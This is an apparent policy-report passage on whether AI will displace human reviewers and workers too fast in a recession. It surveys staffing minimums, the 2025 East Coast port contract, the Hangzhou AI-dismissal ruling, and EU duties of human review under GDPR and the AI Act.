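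The harm comes from displaced workers queuing for training places, instructors and advice, which a country can expand only so fast. When people lose their jobs faster than the system can handle them, each waits longer, and some give up and leave the labour force for retirement or disability benefits. In the main scenario, the system can return about 2.6% of the workforce to jobs each year, and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently is 8% on the slow path and 26% on the fast one.

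Levy Yeyati next asks how much AI would have to raise productivity to make the fast path worthwhile by two measures. The first counts only market output. The second, welfare, also gives some value to the time of people who have stopped working.

| Workers the system can return to jobs each year | Productivity gain needed, welfare | Productivity gain needed, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% of the workforce | 3.4% | 5.5% |
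| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The last row is lower than the one above it because there are so few places that many people give up even on the slow path. Levy Yeyati derives gains of about 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years from low and high OECD estimates. The 9.4% gain is enough to justify speed on the welfare measure in every row, but on the output measure only where capacity is greatest. The 4.1% gain is enough only in the first row, and only on the welfare measure.

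Employers have no reason to consider how a layoff affects other displaced workers in the queue for jobs. In the main scenario, displacing one more person at the busiest moment costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. If that person is displaced five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Delaying some layoffs past the peak would therefore avoid much of this cost without reducing how much work AI eventually does. The paper does not include a recession, but a recession would add people who had lost their jobs for ordinary reasons to the same queue, just when employers were most tempted to automate.

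These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Levy Yeyati assumes the capacity of the retraining system instead of estimating it, and the final share of automation matters just as much. If AI took over 25% of work instead of 35%, the gain needed on the welfare measure would fall from 7.2% to 3.8%, and the case for slowing down would be much weaker. If governments expanded retraining capacity by 5% a year, the required gain in the model would fall only to 6.5%.

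Neither this model nor *The AI Layoff Trap* includes the errors that institutions would miss if they lost their reviewers. Adding them would strengthen the case for replacing workers more slowly, since employers could learn from one another's failures and test new systems against experienced staff. It could also strengthen the case for replacing them faster, because a sufficiently accurate AI reviewer would catch mistakes that a human team never sees, and delay would leave those mistakes in place.

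Keeping reviewers on the payroll does not ensure that they check carefully. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who show that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people an incentive to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive. When reviewers almost never find a mistake, their employer can hardly tell the careful ones from the careless ones.

Slowing all AI adoption would delay good uses as well as bad ones, including tools that help reviewers. There is a stronger case for letting employers install AI but slowing the dismissal of reviewers, at least until the employer has measured how the software performs. At a private insurer whose sales had fallen, a short-time work scheme could help pay to keep reviewers on while the software is tested. A state benefits agency would need either funding to keep its staff or a legal duty to do so.

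## Minimum staffing, limits on machines and legal duties of human review

Governments, unions and courts have sometimes made employers keep people alongside machines even when the machines were cheaper. The rules most likely to survive a recession require a fixed number of people for each train, aircraft, reactor or crane. European laws on automated decisions mostly describe what a reviewer must be able to do and set almost no staffing numbers, so an organisation short of money could cut most of its reviewers and still claim to comply.

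### Limits on machines in the Depression

In July 1933 the US government approved a code for the cotton industry under the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries agree on wages, hours and production. No mill could run its spinning or weaving machines for more than 80 hours a week (two 40-hour shifts). The aim was to stop overproduction and spread the remaining work among more mills.

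Suppose a mill had run two 55-hour shifts with 100 workers on each. Under the code it still needed 200 workers, but its machines ran for 80 hours instead of 110 and it made 27% less cloth. If demand held up, other mills had to hire people to make the rest. But a mill that had run three 40-hour shifts had to close one and dismiss 100 workers.

The limit on hours did not stop mills from replacing people. When hours are capped, a faster machine is worth more, and so is a worker who can mind more looms. Mill workers complained bitterly that managers made them take on extra looms.

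Officials kept changing the limit on machine hours. The government's *Codes of Fair Competition* lists one order suspending the machinery provisions and another reducing the hours further. A later volume adds separate limits for makers of wide bed sheeting and fine goods. In the summer of 1934, officials ordered mills to cut machine hours by a quarter for 12 weeks, which also cut workers' pay. The Act was due to expire in June 1935, as The Online Books Page notes, but the Supreme Court struck it down in May.

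Cotton mills hired workers in 1933, but the code also shortened the working week and set minimum wages, so the effect of the machine limit alone is unknown. The North Carolina History Project's *National Recovery Administration* calls the effect on that state's textile industry "almost entirely bad", though this judgment also covers the whole code.

Germany went further and prohibited the use of cigar-making machines in a law of July 1933. *Hitler Must Triumph*, a newspaper report from that month, says the law was meant to relieve unemployment. The museum text *Machine Shop* adds that the Nazis valued the ban as propaganda. It records 263 tobacco plants with about 13,000 workers in one part of Baden in 1929. Makers of cheroots, a simpler kind of cigar, kept their machines, but other cigars in Baden were still made by hand.

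The ban probably preserved jobs, since Sweden and the Netherlands were already exporting machines that replaced cigar workers. But West Germany repealed it only in December 1958, well into the post-war boom, when foreign competitors had been using machines for decades. A ban like this may only postpone a wave of job losses, because every firm has the same reason to mechanise once the ban ends.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

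On a steam locomotive, the fireman tended the boiler while the engineer drove. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but in 1937 American railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most of them, and some states required large crews by law. The union argued that the fireman was a second lookout and could help if the engineer fell ill. The railroads called it "featherbedding", meaning paying people for unnecessary work.

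In 1962 a presidential commission recommended phasing out firemen on freight and yard diesels. Congress imposed arbitration the next year to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let railroads eliminate about 90% of those jobs. Firemen with ten years' service could stay until they retired or left, while recent recruits received severance pay. The Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's crew laws in 1968 and left legislators to weigh safety against cost. The railroads and the union did not reach a final settlement until 1972, after a 35-year dispute.

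One argument for removing firemen from freight trains was that a brakeman already rode in the cab and could keep a lookout. Railroads later removed most brakemen as well. Each cut can look safe because a colleague remains, and an insurer could use the same reasoning to cut its claims reviewers until only one was left.

### The two-person train crew

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The engineer drives, while the conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. Since June 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has required at least two people on most trains. Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the rule, and the court upheld it by two votes to one in August 2026.

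The rule has several exceptions:

- It does not cover some tourist and passenger trains or trains run by remote control.
- Smaller railroads that had already used one-person crews for two years can continue after notifying the FRA, even with hazardous cargo.
- Smaller railroads can also start using one-person crews after giving notice, if the trains carry no hazardous materials.
- The largest railroads need approval. They must submit a risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

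Railroads that use the notice procedure must also fit an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and eventually stops the train if the engineer stops responding.

The FRA argued that some tasks still need a second person, such as setting hand brakes while the engineer stays in the cab. Railroads now have an automatic system that can stop a train before a collision, but the FRA identified eight safety functions that conductors perform but the system does not. A former engineer testified that a child once stayed on the track despite his horn and bell, until his conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine and waved the child away.

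The dissenting judge, Elizabeth Branch, objected that the FRA had not identified any accident caused by having one person instead of two. In 2019 the agency had looked at much the same research and decided against a rule. Concern about one-person crews had grown after a crude-oil train derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec in 2013 and killed 47 people, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* says that one-person crews have been operating safely.

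Branch is right that the statistical evidence is thin, but that is to be expected, because few American freight trains run with one person and serious accidents are rare. Even a large difference in safety might take many years to show up in the data. The majority quoted an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee".

Costs received less attention. In its 2016 proposal, the FRA estimated them at up to $27.7m over ten years, including extra crew members' wages. Its analysis of the 2024 rule left out the wages railroads would have saved by switching to one-person crews. According to Notice & Comment, the court discounted those savings partly because the FRA might approve some of the switches.

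The rule has survived one change of government. The Trump administration defended the Biden-era rule in court, and the engineers' union BLET praised the administration for doing so. Under the approval procedure, the largest railroads have to show that a smaller crew is safe before they adopt one. No comparable rule requires an insurer or a benefits agency to prove that its software works before it dismisses reviewers.

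### Pilots and reactor operators

US airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight. Large jets also used to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. Manufacturers automated much of that work, and in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely. The job then disappeared as airlines retired their older aircraft.

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise while the other rests. Research for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency found in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, this could not be shown to be as safe as current practice.

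Nuclear plants have the strictest staffing minimum. A US site with a single operating reactor needs at least four licensed operators on each shift, two of them senior. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed operator must be at the controls. These minimums stay the same when electricity prices fall, as long as the reactor is running.

Companies can still get permission to use fewer people. The reactor developer NuScale designed a plant with one control room for up to 12 small reactors and tested its staffing plans in a simulator. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a crew of three licensed operators for the whole plant.

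Staffing minimums protect safety when the required worker still does something that neither a machine nor a remaining colleague can do. The conductor seems to meet that condition, at least on long freight trains. The case for the fireman was much weaker, because the boiler was gone and a brakeman could keep watch. But a list of daily tasks can understate what a second person contributes, because their most valuable tasks may arise only in an emergency. It helps to test a smaller crew under difficult conditions, as NuScale did, before removing anyone.

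Minimum staffing rules also do not guarantee that people are alert. During the pandemic, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let plants apply for temporary exemptions from its limits on working hours, so staff could work up to 86 hours in a week. A plant could meet the minimum even if every operator in the control room was tired.

### The East Coast port contract

Unions can win similar protection through bargaining. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) represents their employers. USMX and ILA's *Master Contract*, signed in March 2025, runs until 30 September 2030.

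The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Other technology is allowed, but employers must agree on staffing before they even buy it. If a terminal wants a new system, the process is as follows:

1. The employer writes to the union, describing the technology, its effects and the number of people it would need.
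2. Local negotiators have 120 days to reach an agreement.
3. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the remaining issues.
4. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days.
5. The arbitrator must issue a binding decision within 30 days of the end of the hearings.

The process can therefore take 210 days plus the hearings for a contested system, or longer if both sides agree to extend the deadlines. That is long enough to prevent an employer from automating within weeks of a fall in trade. Minor changes can skip the process if they don't reduce jobs or hours and both sides' representatives agree.

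The most specific staffing rule concerns new yard cranes, which stack containers and can be operated remotely. Each crane must have at least one operator whenever the terminal is serving trucks at the gate while loading or unloading a ship. When the terminal is only serving a ship, local negotiators set the number of operators. Cranes installed before the contract keep their existing staffing.

Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that employers also promised an extra job for each existing semi-automated crane, and that in New Jersey the new jobs will involve maintenance. The contract itself does not promise this. Labor Notes points out that even with the extra jobs, such cranes need less labour than conventional equipment. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 to the 116 it already has.

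Independent auditors can check whether technology works as the employer said it would. A terminal that breaks the rules pays a penalty of $10,000 a day. That equals about 23 eight-hour days of basic pay for an experienced dockworker, at the $54 hourly rate in effect since October 2026. A large terminal might save more than the penalty by replacing dozens of operators. But if the terminal refuses to admit a violation, the union can withhold labour, which would probably cost the terminal far more.

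The previous contract already banned full automation, S&P Global (2023) reported. The union did not get everything it wanted, since it had also opposed semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive.

Employers say that new cranes increase the number of jobs. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could once handle 775,000 containers and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. That argument depends on growing trade. The contract protects the ratio of people to working machines but not the total number of jobs, so if a terminal needed only 25 of its 40 cranes in a recession, the contract would require only 25 operators.

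Oversight may depend on the ratio of staff to workload. If a terminal handles fewer containers, it needs fewer people to watch the cranes. A benefits agency has more cases in a recession, so it would have to hire to keep a fixed ratio.

### Courts and dismissals because of AI

Courts have begun to decide whether replacement by AI is a lawful reason for dismissal. A technology company in Hangzhou, China, used language models to take over the work of an employee the courts identified only as Zhou. It offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan a month, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). When he refused, the company dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation.

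Zhou wanted more and took the case to arbitrators, who found the dismissal unlawful. The company lost in a district court and again on appeal. Jungco (2026), in *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, reports that the company had to pay Zhou over 260,000 yuan (about $38,000). That is roughly 17 months of the reduced salary.

According to Fortune (2026), the court said that companies cannot dismiss people or cut their pay unilaterally because of technological progress. But its reasoning gives employers more room to justify dismissals in a recession. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the company's grounds did not include "business downsizing or operational difficulties". A company with collapsing sales could argue that it was dismissing people on those grounds.

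Chinese law also has a separate procedure for larger layoffs, which requires employers to consult staff and report to the labour authorities. Employers can use it when they face serious operating difficulties, or after a major technological change if they still have too many staff after trying to change employees' contracts. A ruling about one employee is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat the dismissal of a whole department. Chinese courts are also not bound by other courts' judgments, though a well-publicised one may influence them.

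A Spanish labour court took a similar view in 2019, ruling that a company had unfairly dismissed an administrative employee after software robots had taken over the employee's work. In most of the US, employers can dismiss workers for almost any reason that is not discriminatory or otherwise illegal, so replacing a worker with AI would rarely be unlawful in itself.

Rulings like these make dismissal more expensive but do not require an employer to keep a particular check. An insurer that compensated its reviewers properly could still close the whole team.

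### European duties of human review

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally have such an effect.

The right has three exceptions. An organisation can decide automatically when this is necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law allows it and includes safeguards. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. People who don't know about these rights, or have no time to use them, may never get a human review.

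The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an employer could have someone approve every decision without reading it. European data protection authorities have tried to close it by stating in guidance that human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

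The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

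| | Competence | Authority | Time | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only in guidance | Only in guidance | Not mentioned | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to understand the system | Must be able to override or stop it | Not mentioned | Two, for remote biometric identification |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Required, with training | Required | Perhaps part of "necessary support" | None |

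The exception in the last column covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control. Even here, the Act sets no minimum team size, only the number of people who must check each match. If matches doubled and the team stayed the same size, each person would have half as long to check each one.

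The AI Act's two articles did not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August, but an amending law that postponed them came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the main list of high-risk uses, which includes public benefits. Other high-risk systems have until 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A recession in 2027 would therefore start before most of these duties applied.

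Even then, the duties will not apply to many systems. The list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, but does not specifically mention claims processing. A system on the list can also be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished, unless it profiles people. A European agency with a case reader like Michigan's might try to use that exemption. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities eventually have to comply. An employer could therefore have a reason to install a system before the deadline.

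The US has a narrower duty of this kind for food aid. Federal law requires state employees hired on merit to decide who is eligible for SNAP, which helps explain why Michigan's specialists still make the decisions. But the law does not set the number of specialists a state needs or the time they should spend on a case.

### Whether human review excuses bad systems

Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar of algorithms and public policy, argues that such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Most relied on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people usually cannot do this reliably. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and may add their own biases.

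He therefore thinks a requirement for human review can legitimise a system that a government should never have adopted. Officials can cite the reviewer as a safeguard when they buy the system, and blame the reviewer when it fails. The agency and the vendor then escape responsibility, although they chose the system and the reviewer often had little power over it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Under his proposal, Michigan's unemployment agency would have had to show that a mismatch in wage records was good evidence of fraud before it accused anyone.

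Michigan's experience gives some support to both Green and his critics. The state later reversed 85% of the fraud findings its software had made alone and 44% of those that involved an investigator. The second figure is very poor for a safeguard, but on this rough comparison, even poor human review may have prevented many false accusations.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) reply that a reviewer may be there to explain a decision, treat someone with dignity or keep a service running when the software fails, as well as to correct errors. They argue that regulators should say which of these jobs they want the reviewer to do, then design the whole system around it, including the reviewer's working conditions. On this view, much of the failure Green describes comes from giving people an impossible job.

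Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that reviewers can be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes overseeing the overseers, for example by making them justify their decisions and by having several people decide together. Both measures cost money, so an agency might drop them in a recession.

Green's proposal would also be costly, because an agency with a growing queue would need experienced staff to test its oversight before it could install any automated system, and it might ask for an emergency exemption. But he seems right that when reviewers have only seconds to read each case, requiring their signature mostly protects the organisation.

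### Which rules still bind when budgets fall

A recession makes these rules harder to follow because employers have the same duties but less money to meet them. The benefits agency in the earlier example ended up with 15 reviewers for 30,000 decisions a day. If a law required a person to approve every decision, reviewers working eight-hour days could spend about 14 seconds on each. The agency would need 500 reviewers to spend eight minutes on each.

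An agency that used 15 reviewers could say that a qualified person with the authority to refuse had approved every decision. A court might eventually find that 14 seconds was not enough, but somebody would first have to complain and obtain the agency's records. It is much easier to prove that a driver or reactor operator was missing.

| Rule | What it fixes | Main way to loosen it | Effect when budgets fall |
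|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control room | At least four licensed operators per shift at a single-reactor site | Exemption for a tested design | Still binds while the reactor runs |
| Airline flight | Two pilots per flight | A change in the regulations | Still binds, but fewer flights need fewer pilots |
| US train crew | Two people on most trains | Notice or FRA approval | Still binds, though savings give railroads more reason to seek approval |
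| East Coast ports | One operator per new yard crane at busy times | Local bargaining at other times | Binds until 2030, but fewer working cranes need fewer operators |
| Hangzhou ruling | No staffing level | Evidence of business difficulty | Probably weaker |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human involvement in some decisions | Consent, contract, another law or token review | Binds, but does not protect the number of reviewers |
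| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Reviewers' abilities and powers | Exemptions, or too little time per case | Will bind from December 2027 at the earliest, with the same weakness |

The two Depression rules would pass this test, since governments introduced them because of a slump. But they limited machines in order to create work, and neither required human review.

A review rule could set a minimum ratio of reviewers to decisions, much as California's hospital staffing rules set a minimum ratio of nurses to patients. A nurse on a general medical or surgical ward there can have at most five patients. The benefits agency originally had one reviewer for every 300 daily decisions. If a law fixed that ratio, the agency would need 100 reviewers to make 30,000 decisions a day. With only 15, it could make at most 4,500.

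That would protect the quality of decisions, but most applicants would have to wait, and in a recession many would need help urgently. Officials would soon face pressure to waive the ratio. They could exempt urgent payments in advance and check those cases afterwards, as YouTube did with appeals when its reviewers went home.

If the software improved, a fixed ratio could also preserve jobs that were no longer needed, as happened with firemen on diesel locomotives. The FRA's approval procedure suggests a way to avoid this. The ratio would apply by default, but an agency using the software could apply for a lower one after testing the software against cases that experienced reviewers had already checked. The agency would have to publish its error rates every year, and the regulator could restore the old ratio if they rose. The regulator would need its own experienced staff to judge the application,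 and they could also lose their jobs when budgets fall.
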